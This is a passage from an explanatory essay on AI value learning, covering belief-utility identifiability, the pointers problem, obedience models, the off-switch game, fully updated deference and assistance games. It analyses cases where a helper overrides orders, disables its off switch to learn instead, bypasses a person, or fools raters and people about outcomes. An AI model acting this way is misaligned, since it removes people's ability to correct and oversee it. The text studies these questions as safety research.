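Some cases of this kind can be detected from a person's choices. In one of Baccelli's variations, the husband would become more cautious about money if his wife died, so that the utility of $x$ dollars would fall from $x$ to $\sqrt{x}$. With a prize of 100 dollars, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10 per cent chance and can happen only if the operation succeeds than bet on the operation failing, which has a 50 per cent chance. With a prize of 9 dollars, he would rather bet on failure. This violates Savage's axiom that changing the prize should not change which event a person prefers to bet on.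 But a husband for whom all money would lose nine tenths of its value if his wife died violates none of the axioms. He bets like a man who is 91 per cent confident that the operation will succeed and values money the same either way.

Jacques Drèze, who began publishing on the problem in 1961, looked for a solution in cases where people can influence which state comes about. Karni's theory also includes such actions. Suppose a health insurance policy pays exactly enough to make someone indifferent to having a heart attack. They then have no reason to diet to prevent one, and a bad cholesterol test won't change how willing they are to diet. Karni uses patterns like this to find payments that equalise utility across states, then derives a single set of probabilities from those payments. The method could work for health, but not for events people can't influence, such as tomorrow's rain.

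### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

Demski's version of the argument comes from a different theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*. In it, a person ranks propositions by how glad they would be to learn that each was true. Every proposition has a probability and a desirability. Its desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

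In 1966 Ethan Bolker proved how far such a ranking determines the two quantities. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, states the result. Take a pair $prob_0$ and $des_0$ that fits the person's ranking, scaled so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0 and some other proposition has desirability 1. Pick a number $c$ for which $1+c\,des_0(X)$ stays above some positive number for every proposition $X$. Then this pair fits the ranking equally well:

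$$prob_c(X)=prob_0(X)\,\big(1+c\,des_0(X)\big),\qquad des_c(X)=des_0(X)\,\frac{1+c}{1+c\,des_0(X)}.$$

The ranking determines the probabilities only when the person's preferences are unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how strongly they can feel about something. Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons why nobody should have such preferences, so he expects the ambiguity to be normal.

These weights depend only on how desirable a proposition is, so they are more restricted than Karni's and cannot turn the sceptic into the homebody. They can still mislead a helper, as an example in Demski's post *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* (2018) shows. A traveller has to go left or right and thinks two worlds are equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path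 to a swamp. The traveller also thinks they are equally likely to take either path. Setting $c=-0.5$ changes the numbers as follows.

| | Probability | Desirability | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Left World, go right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.33 |
| Right World, go left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.2 |
| Right World, go right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.33 |

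The traveller prefers to go left with both sets of numbers. Going left scores 0.25 and going right scores −0.25 with the original set, and they score 0.14 and −0.11 with the new set. But a helper that gives Left World a 30 per cent chance and treats the desirabilities as utilities would go right with the original set and left with the new one.

Under the new numbers, going left is evidence of being in Right World, with a probability of 71 per cent, although the traveller's choice has nothing to do with which world they are in. This odd correlation seems a good reason to reject the numbers. Demski agreed that it was weird and that Savage's axioms exclude it, but thought the axioms were "cheating" by doing so. Joyce similarly criticises theories that are meant to give unique probabilities, because they require that for any two events there be a pair of prospects whose outcomes are equally desirable,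 whichever events occur, and often no plausible pair exists. Rejecting odd correlations would also not settle the rain example, where neither description has any.

Demski concluded in *Policy Alignment* that probability and utility may be a single object, which some researchers call "probutility". He imagined an agent that wants to maximise love and appears to ignore evidence that love isn't real. We could say that the agent thinks a loveless universe is almost impossible, or that it doesn't care what happens in one. It acts the same way in either case. On this view, asking for a person's utility function alone may be a mistake, because the function has no definite meaning without a fixed set of probabilities to go with it.

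### What could tell belief and utility apart

Shah accepted this as a reason to think in terms of probutilities, but felt that belief and utility clearly differ in the real world. He suggested, for example, that probabilities change in response to new information while idealised utilities do not.

We can test this with the rain example. Suppose the evening sky is clear, and a clear sky is four times as likely before a sunny day as before a wet one. The sceptic's probability of rain falls from 20 to 5.9 per cent, and the homebody's from 50 to 20 per cent.

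| After seeing a clear sky | Chance of rain | Expected utility, rain ticket | Expected utility, sun ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.059 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Homebody | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

Both now want the sun ticket, and for both the rain ticket is worth 62.5 per cent as much as the sun ticket. They change their minds at the same point, when the evidence favours sun by more than 2.5 to 1. This is true of any evidence $E$, because updating multiplies the probability of each state by $P(E\mid s)$ and the weights still cancel:

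$$\hat\pi(s\mid E)\,\hat u(x,s)\;\propto\;\pi(s)\,\gamma(s)\,P(E\mid s)\,\frac{u(x)}{\gamma(s)}\;=\;\pi(s)\,P(E\mid s)\,u(x).$$

Both people obey Shah's rule, since evidence changes their probabilities but not their utilities. The rule excludes accounts in which a clear sky changes how much someone values money, but it doesn't determine what they initially believed. Karni mentions an exception, again involving influence over events. If an insurer is wrong about the starting beliefs of a customer who can affect their own risk, it may mispredict what the customer will want after getting new information, even if it was right about what they wanted before.

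The calculation also shows that a helper can sometimes pass on knowledge without settling the question. Suppose it starts from the person's own beliefs, whatever they are, and updates them on evidence that favours sun by 17 to 12. A sceptic's probability of rain would fall from 20 to 15 per cent and a homebody's from 50 to 41 per cent, and both would still want the rain ticket. The problem arises when the helper treats 15 per cent as the final probability and combines it with utilities that may belong with different beliefs.

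To tell the sceptic from the homebody, the helper needs evidence other than bets. The simplest approach is to ask each person how likely they think rain is. Joyce recommends treating a person's confidence in different propositions as a fact in its own right, alongside their preferences. If their comparisons of likelihood are consistent and fine-grained enough, a theorem by Villegas shows that exactly one set of probabilities fits them. Joyce argues that belief cannot just be a part of preference, because a Buddhist who has extinguished every desire can still think that some events are unlikely.

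People may misreport what they believe, so a record of their predictions is useful too. If someone has put the chance of rain at 20 per cent on a hundred evenings, and it rained after about twenty of them, it would be strange if they secretly believed it was 50 per cent. A record of their bets without the stated figures would not help, because the homebody makes the same bets.

The helper could also ask which ticket the person would want if the chance of rain were exactly 20 per cent. A sceptic would still want the rain ticket, which would have an expected utility of 2, against 0.8 for the sun ticket. A homebody would want the sun ticket, by 1.28 to 0.8. Karni and David Schmeidler built a theory on preferences like these, over lotteries that specify the probability of each state. Karni and colleagues report that the theory yields a single set of probabilities and allows utility to depend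 on the state. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some such way.

The objection is strong against a helper that learns only by watching, as in pure inverse reinforcement learning, because such a helper has to assume what it cannot observe. The objection is much weaker against a helper that can talk to people. Demski's suggestion that the true utility function may not exist on its own depends on the idea that only preferences count as evidence about a mind. Joyce gives good reasons to reject that idea, and most people would say they know the difference between thinking rain unlikely and not caring whether it rains.

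### When people also make mistakes

The sceptic and the homebody are both rational, but real people aren't, so the helper has to work out how they make decisions as well as their utility and beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) splits a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. A pair fits if the planner turns the reward into the policy the person follows. At least four pairs fit someone who always takes the ticket with the higher expected payout.

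| Planner | Reward | A helper that pursues this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Gaining money | Wins money for the person |
| Picks the worst option | Losing money | Loses the person's money |
| Ignores the reward and follows the person's usual rule | None | Has nothing to pursue |
| Picks the best option | Following the person's usual rule | Copies the person |

All four pairs predict every choice perfectly, so further observation cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem either. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. The last two rows need programs only slightly longer than the shortest one for the person's behaviour, and no pair that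 reproduces the behaviour can have a much shorter program than that. The correct account of a real person may well need a longer program, because it also has to specify which of their actions were mistakes.

Armstrong's own response was to add assumptions. According to Demski's later post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), he reasoned that people often work out correctly what others want and believe, so they must have prior knowledge that makes this possible. Designers could try to give an AI the same knowledge, for example by having it treat an expression of regret as a sign that the person had made a mistake.

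Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument may prove too much. A similar argument would show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, yet physicists seem to separate them. He also questioned whether the correct account of a person is more complex than the alternatives. It might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, just as a few laws are the shortest way to generate many observations. This is a fair challenge to the last two rows of the table, but not to the second, because a double reversal is as simple as the original, however compact the original is. Ruling it out requires an assumption about people, such as that they usually try to get what they want. That assumption is easy to accept. Ordinary cases are harder, such as deciding whether someone who keeps buying lottery tickets enjoys them or misjudges the odds.

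### The pointers problem

Even a helper that knows exactly what a person believes and values might be unable to act on those values, because they may concern things that do not appear in the helper's own model of the world. John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

Wentworth's argument starts from the fact that people value things they infer from what they see and hear, such as other people's happiness, rather than the sights and sounds themselves. Statisticians would call these inferred things latent variables. People also want them to be real. Someone who cares whether a missing friend is alive wants the friend to be alive, not just to believe it, and may never find out. A helper that aimed only to improve the person's estimate of these things could do so by lying or leaving things out. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from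 pictures. If people rank a world lower when its pictures show mass graves in the news, the AI may learn to prefer worlds where massacres go unreported.

The helper should therefore pursue the thing the person values, but the person may be wrong about whether it exists. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. If the helper plans with the person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong. If it plans with a better model, that model may not contain what the person values. Wentworth considered this problem worse than the misspecified models that Steinhardt and Evans had warned about, because designers can improve the AI's model but can't choose the person's. He made an exception for AI that purely mimics people, which has other problems.

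In his 2021 post, Demski distinguished this problem from several related ones, including the identifiability problem that Armstrong raised and the problem that nobody can evaluate a whole world in their head. He also thought the ghost example needed more work. If someone knows how they would revise their values on learning that there are no ghosts, the helper can act on the revised values. The case is harder when a person's ideas of honesty, diligence and family duty all rest on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. They might keep all, some or none of these values after learning that there are no ghosts, and they wouldn't trust their own first reaction. A commenter replied that such a mind is contrived, since most people would go on protecting their families whatever they learned about ghosts.

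Demski's other example is more realistic. Many psychologists think depression is a group of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as one underlying condition. Suppose a person wants to be less depressed, and the helper's model contains only low mood, poor sleep and withdrawal from others. Each has a severity of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Treatment A would reduce them to 7, 2 and 6, and treatment B to 3, 7 and 7.

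| How the helper measures depression | Now | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 8 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Mood only | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Average with mood counted twice | 8 | 5.5 | 5 |

Which treatment the helper should choose depends on how depression is measured, and the person's values don't determine the measure because the person thinks of depression as a single thing. The helper could also try to convince the person that they were cured, which Demski gives as an example of what we don't want.

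As Demski describes it, Wentworth suggested looking for the best translation between the two models. Demski objected that there might be no good translation, in which case the helper should recognise this instead of using the least bad one. He proposed that the helper pursue the person's values using whatever models the person believes track the things they care about. Someone can have a concept of depression and still think that an excellent psychiatrist judges it better than they do. If the person in the example believes that the measure which counts mood twice tracks depression best, the helper should use that measure and choose treatment B.

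This is a sensible answer where the person has someone or something to trust. It also makes the helper rely on the person's beliefs again, because even a helper that set out to use only their utilities would need their opinion on which parts of its model those utilities refer to.

### What a preference-following helper still has to separate

Demski proposed policy alignment partly to avoid these problems. A helper that follows the person's preferences needs only the product of probability and utility. That product is the same for the sceptic and the homebody, so the helper takes the rain ticket for both.

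A preference-following helper can even use its own forecasts without separating the person's utility from their beliefs. Suppose the person tells it to take the rain ticket whenever it puts the chance of rain above 29 per cent, and the sun ticket otherwise. They may be a homebody who trusts the forecasts. Or they may value money equally in all weather but think the helper greatly exaggerates the chance of rain, so they take a forecast of 29 per cent to mean a real chance of about 9. If the helper forecasts 15 per cent, it takes the sun ticket whichever explanation is true. A utility-maximising helper needs to know which is true, because it should take the sun ticket for the homebody but overrule the person who distrusts its forecasts and take the rain ticket.

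This advantage has limits. One approach Wentworth considered was to rank the helper's actions by what the person expects of them. He pointed out that this works only if people can foresee the effects, have an accurate model of the world, and can fit the actions into that model at all. Someone in a premodern society could hardly have had an opinion about genetic engineering. Demski acknowledged a similar problem. The evidence a helper acts on may include parts no human could understand, so the helper would have to describe its policy in a simplified form, and he admitted it was unclear what would make such a description correct.

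The helper also has to decide which of the person's apparent beliefs to count. Suppose the rain ticket now pays only 2 dollars, money is worth the same in any weather, and it has been dry for five days. The person thinks rain is due and gives it a 50 per cent chance, although the local records support 20 per cent and show that dry spells make no difference. At 50 per cent they want the rain ticket, which is worth 1 to them against 0.5, but at 20 per cent they would want the sun ticket, worth 0.8 against 0.4. A preference-following helper should take the rain ticket if 50 per cent is their considered view of the local weather, but the sun ticket if it is a slip they would correct after a moment's thought. They ask for the rain ticket either way, so the helper again needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Demski conceded this in *Policy Alignment*, writing that people's beliefs are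 probably incoherent and that the AI would have to work out what is "irrational" and what is "real" in them, just as value learning must do for utilities.

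## Following orders, acting on inferred preferences, and asking

A helper that can't tell a person's mistakes from their considered views could simply follow orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what the person loses when it does.

In this model, the person and the helper share a reward that only the person knows at the start. Each round, the person orders an action, and the helper either carries it out or does something else. The reward for action $a$ is $\theta^{\top}\phi(a)$, where $\phi(a)$ lists the action's features and $\theta$ gives the weights the person puts on them. The person is noisily rational and gives order $o$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta^{\top}\phi(o)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, they almost always order the best action, and when it is very large, they order nearly at random. The rounds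 are independent, so the helper gains nothing by experimenting.

Write $h$ for the history of situations and orders, $o_n$ for the latest order and $\pi_R(h)$ for what the helper does. Milli and colleagues define obedience $\mathcal{O}$ and autonomy advantage $\Delta$ as

$$\mathcal{O}_n=P\big(\pi_R(h)=o_n\big),\qquad \Delta_n=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n,\pi_R(h))-R(s_n,o_n)\big].$$

Obedience is the probability that the helper follows the order. Autonomy advantage is the helper's expected reward minus the expected reward from following the order. A helper that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero.

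The best helper in this model infers $\theta$ from the orders by Bayesian IRL and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the helper needs only the posterior mean of $\theta$, the average of the possible weights by their probability. Such a helper never does worse in expectation than an obedient one, because

$$\max_a\,\phi_n(a)^{\top}\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid h]\;\ge\;\phi_n(o_n)^{\top}\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid h].$$

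The left side is the value of the helper's choice and the right side is the value of obeying. As in Good's theorem, the inequality holds because the helper can still take the other option, which here is to obey.

Suppose a person always wants the same drink in the afternoon but names the wrong one, tea or coffee, one time in five. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a helper that always obeys averages 0.8. A second helper starts out undecided and infers the preference from all the orders so far. It obeys the first order, but if it has heard "tea" three times and then hears "coffee", the odds are still 16 to 1 for tea, so it brings tea. In the long run it averages almost 1, nearly 0.2 more than the obedient helper. If the person names the wrong drink 40 per cent of the time, this advantage approaches 0.4, but the helper learns more slowly. The same four orders would put the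 odds at only 2.25 to 1 for tea.

Milli and colleagues also proved that the best helper always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person never errs, each order is the best action under every reward the helper still considers possible, so the helper has no reason to disobey. If the person does err, a helper whose prior includes the true reward eventually learns it, and then obeys only when the order is the best action.

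### When the helper's model leaves something out

These results assume that the helper has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues simulated helpers with wrong models, using ten actions per round, ten randomly drawn features and $\beta=2$. A helper with extra features in its model obeyed more than it would have with the right ones, but still achieved more utility than an obedient helper. A helper with missing features obeyed too little and could achieve less utility than an obedient one.

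The drinks example shows why. Suppose the person never misspeaks, but wants coffee after sleeping badly, which happens one day in five, and tea otherwise. The helper hears four orders for tea to every one for coffee, as before. If its model doesn't include sleep, it treats the coffee orders as slips and always brings tea. It earns 0.8 while an obedient helper earns 1, so its advantage is now −0.2. A helper that keeps track of sleep can learn whether sleep matters, and loses only some time if sleep doesn't.

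Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period to detect features missing from the helper's model. The helper obeys the first ten orders. For each order separately, it finds the weights that best explain the order and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. If too many orders fail this check, the helper keeps obeying after the trial. For example, if the model's only feature is price, the best of ten options is either the cheapest or the most expensive, whatever weight the person gives to price, so an order for any of the other eight fails the check. In the simulations, a helper with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

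The check wouldn't work for the drinks, though. With only two options, some weight on "is tea" explains any single order, so every order passes. The method needs choices varied enough that an incomplete model would fail to explain them.

It also relies on a simpler estimate of the reward, which uses the weights that make the orders most probable and ignores the prior. A helper that uses this estimate follows the first order whenever any weights could make that order best. It also acts the same way whatever value of $\beta$ it assumes, because changing $\beta$ only rescales the estimated weights. A helper that uses the posterior mean has neither property. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent sure that the person wants tea, and the first order is for coffee. If it assumes that the person misspeaks 20 per cent of the time, it still favours tea by 9 to 4. If it assumes 5 per cent, it favours coffee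 by 19 to 9. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should aim for helpers that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now helpers should err on the side of obedience.

People in this model know the reward, see the same situation as the helper, and err only through noise. Someone who refuses lottery tickets because they don't know the winning number isn't making a random error, and a helper that misjudges what they know may conclude that they dislike tickets. The inequality still holds for such a person if the helper models their knowledge correctly, because it can still choose to obey. But the condition for complete obedience fails, because a perfectly rational person who doesn't know the winning number will give orders that the helper has reason to overrule.

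The result also doesn't favour a utility-maximising helper over a preference-following one. Someone who knows that they often name the wrong drink would want the helper to correct them, so both helpers would bring tea, and only a helper that follows the order literally would do worse.

### The off-switch game

Disobedience matters most when the order is to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a helper that is considering an action and is unsure how good the person would find it. The helper can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

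The plan from the earlier examples gains 100 if it is good and loses 1,000 if it is bad. The helper is 95 per cent sure that it is good, and the person knows whether it is.

| The helper | Plan is good | Plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the person | +100 | 0 | 95 |

Waiting is worth 50 more than acting. This equals the value of a perfect test of the plan, because the person's decision serves as that test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a helper never loses by waiting for a rational person to decide, and strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

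The gain from waiting shrinks when the person makes mistakes. If they decide correctly with the same probability $r$ whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth $145r-50$, which is better than acting if $r$ exceeds about 66 per cent. A helper that is 99.9 per cent sure of the plan would wait only if the person is right more than about 99 per cent of the time, and a completely certain helper would wait only if the person never errs.

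For a helper whose beliefs about the action's utility $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the incentive to wait as

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H'(U)\big]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, $\pi_H'$ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the helper's best guess. The first term is the gain from the person's tendency to stop bad actions more often than good ones. The second is the helper's expected loss if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of irrationality, and shows that the helper's choice depends on only five statistics.

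Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a helper was most valuable to the person, on average, when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made the helper more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making a helper as unsure as possible. Some people also shouldn't have the off switch. The researchers give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

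The game does not help in Demski's case of the disputed plan, because the helper has already taken the person's opinion into account and so learns nothing by waiting.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the helper knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The helper has code for the job, and only the helper knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of zero, and running it has the following payoffs.

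| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the helper always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. Their best policy is then to allow it on version 2.0 and stop it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. In the best pair of policies, which averages 1.75, the helper runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The person still allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it on 1.0, but now they avoid the crash without giving up the payoff of 3 from legacy code on version 1.0.

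So the helper sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares. Because both start from the same probabilities and want the same thing, the person would approve of this policy beforehand, but not of every action it leads to. For example, on version 2.0, a person who knew the code was legacy code would have stopped the helper.

Garber and colleagues proved that a helper never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows, and can always wait if the person knows everything it knows. Between these extremes, the effects of knowledge are less predictable. In another version of the game, the person learns the full version number instead of only its first digit. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the helper now waits for only one of the two types of code instead of both.

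Talking helps more than waiting in silence. If the helper can tell the person which type of code it has, the person can make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. In general, a helper that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person. Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the helper one more possible message makes it switch from always waiting to almost never waiting.

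The theorems require the person and the helper to start from the same prior, which rules out disagreements like the one over Demski's plan. Garber and colleagues leave different priors to future work. They also point out that the payoff may not include everything the person cares about, so a policy that is optimal in the game can still be undesirable.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a broader objection to relying on a helper's uncertainty. According to *updated deference*, an AI unsure of its ideal target might let people shut it down because they know something about the target that it doesn't. But it would often do better to learn the target by observing them. Once it has learned all it can and is "fully updated", it has no further reason to defer.

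Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this. In their game, the helper can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. They wrote that if the helper had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the plan example, if the person decides correctly 90 per cent of the time, waiting for their decision is worth 80.5. Disabling the switch and watching the person instead would be worth 95 if watching settled the question for certain, so the helper would prefer to do that.

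On one view, a helper that has correctly learned what the person values need not defer. In the model of Milli and colleagues, this is the outcome to aim for, because the helper ignores only mistaken orders. Shah's view that true utilities and true beliefs would be enough implies the same.

The answer doesn't help if the helper has learned the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI whose makers believe they have programmed it to optimise their preferences. It plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to study people's taste in colours, but no reason to let them stop it. The helper without a record of sleep has a mild form of the same fault, because hearing more orders only makes it surer that coffee is a slip. *Am I understanding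 the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a forum question, similarly argues that learning people's true utility function is the easy step, since even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn it for its own purposes.

Designers can reduce this danger by giving the helper a broader model of what people might care about, as the results on surplus features suggest, but they can't be sure that the model includes everything that matters. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that with a person of limited rationality, a helper stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the person's utility. For shutdown, they propose giving the person's instruction absolute priority over the helper's other tasks, so that no gain on those tasks could outweigh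 it. This stronger safeguard doesn't depend on the helper remaining unsure, but it means that the helper also obeys mistaken instructions to shut down, however much the person loses by them.

Benavoli and colleagues also found a source of apparent irrationality other than slips. A person who can't compare two options but has to choose between them may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A helper that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for unreliability and have less reason to defer. They propose letting people answer that they can't choose.

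The objection refutes the claim that uncertainty alone will keep a helper open to correction, but it doesn't show that a helper with a sound model of the person would harm them.

### How questions arise in assistance games

The off-switch game is a special case of an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the helper act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on parameters $\theta$, which only the person knows at the start. The aim is to find a pair of policies with the highest expected total reward,

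$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big],$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the helper, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

The helper asks a question when the answer is worth more than the interruption, without needing a rule that tells it to ask. Suppose the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. A helper that thinks there is an 80 per cent chance the person wants tea expects 0.8 if it brings tea now and 0.9 if it asks first, so it asks. Above 90 per cent, it brings tea without asking. A helper that imitates people making their own drinks would never ask, and neither would one that first infers a reward and then acts as if that reward were certain. In 2020, Shah and several colleagues argued for assistance games partly because these games combine learning and acting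 in a single policy, which allows behaviour such as active learning to emerge.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Because people rate one answer at a time, the model has little incentive to ask what they meant. People can also be fooled into rating unhelpful answers highly. In an assistance game, the helper's score depends on the true reward, so it gains nothing by fooling the person.

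Assistance games are hard to solve, and earlier experiments had used around ten or fewer possible rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft, the block-building game. The person builds a house whose design only they can see, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

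Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the rewards and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for a good plan. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 1,000 rounds with a simulated person and houses that neither method had been trained on.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
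|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated person finished more of the house with 21 per cent fewer actions. PPO probably failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing.

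Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by imitation, using pretraining and fine-tuning, as developers do for language models. AssistanceZero did much better, both with a simulated person and with real players. The players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated it considerably more helpful than the imitation-trained assistant and nearly as helpful as a human expert.

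This is good evidence that a helper that infers a goal can outperform one that imitates, but only when the person knows more than the helper. The players knew what they wanted to build, and the helper had no private knowledge that they might have disputed. The helper couldn't ask questions in words because it could only move, place or break a block, or do nothing. It learned from corrections instead. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one extra block, it removed the others. Imitation still had a role, because the best simulated people combined planning with a model trained to imitate real players.

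### Treating actions as messages

A person can choose actions that reveal what they want, even when nobody has asked them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, showed that a helper that ignores this possibility can become impossible to correct.

In their example, a person and a helper each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if they were alone, so someone who wants B is equally likely to start with either block. If the helper's prior probability for A is $b$, then after seeing the person place a block at the side, it can raise that probability to at most

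$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b=0.2$ this is one third, so the helper still expects B and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the helper puts its block at the side. Either way they finish with B, so the person cannot get A. The same happens whenever $b$ is below one third.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's helper assumes that the person has foreseen how an ordinary helper would respond. Someone who wanted B would do better to start on top, because that would leave no doubt, so the helper infers that a block at the side means A. The person can then get either shape, whatever the helper believed at first. The paper proves that this kind of reasoning gives an optimal solution in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

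The method works less well if people don't signal. With $b=0.2$, the two helpers build the wrong shape at the following rates.

| Helper | People who act as if alone | People who signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 20% | 20% |
| Treats actions as signals | 40% | 0% |

The second helper makes more mistakes with people who don't think about how it will respond, but those people can learn to control it. Nobody can learn to get shape A from the first helper. A helper that could ask "Which shape?" would avoid both problems.

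Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how well a person and a helper can do when they have to learn each other's signals from scratch. In their repeated game, the person's preference can change from round to round, and the helper sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies, far too many to try. They gave the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over time, the average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

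The guaranteed shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the helper agree on a code in advance, the guaranteed shortfall grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes 4 times as many rounds. The helper in this model learns the true reward after every round, which a real helper often can't.

### Asking before acting

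In the off-switch game, waiting for the person doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues note that the main results depend on this assumption, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. If asking about the plan reduces the payoff by 2, a helper that is 95 per cent sure of the plan still gains 48 by asking, but one that is 99.9 per cent sure would lose 1, so it goes ahead without asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice to tasks with many steps, at each of which the helper can act or ask. The helper's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned and doesn't depend on built-in uncertainty about what the person values.

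A 2018 comment on *Policy Alignment* proposed a compromise between Demski's two aims. The helper would maximise the person's utility, but ask them whenever the result was far from what they would want. If the person trusted the helper to buy a cheap lottery ticket but not to carry out the plan, it would ask only about the plan.

To apply this rule, the helper has to estimate what the person would want, just as a preference-following helper does. If it wrongly expects an objection, it only asks an unnecessary question, but if it wrongly expects agreement, it goes ahead without asking and carries out a plan the person would have objected to.

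The proposal must also specify what the helper does if the person says no. In Demski's example, the helper has already predicted the objection, so it will go ahead anyway if it treats the answer only as evidence. Asking protects the person only if the answer is binding, which means the helper follows the person's preferences on every question it asks. It can still use its own judgement where the two nearly agree and the person has least reason to object.

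The person's answer also depends on whether the helper shares what it has observed and whether it asks about a single action or a policy. For example, someone who would turn down ticket 31077 may still accept the policy that selects it.

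## How a helper that needs approval can outperform the person, and how approval misleads

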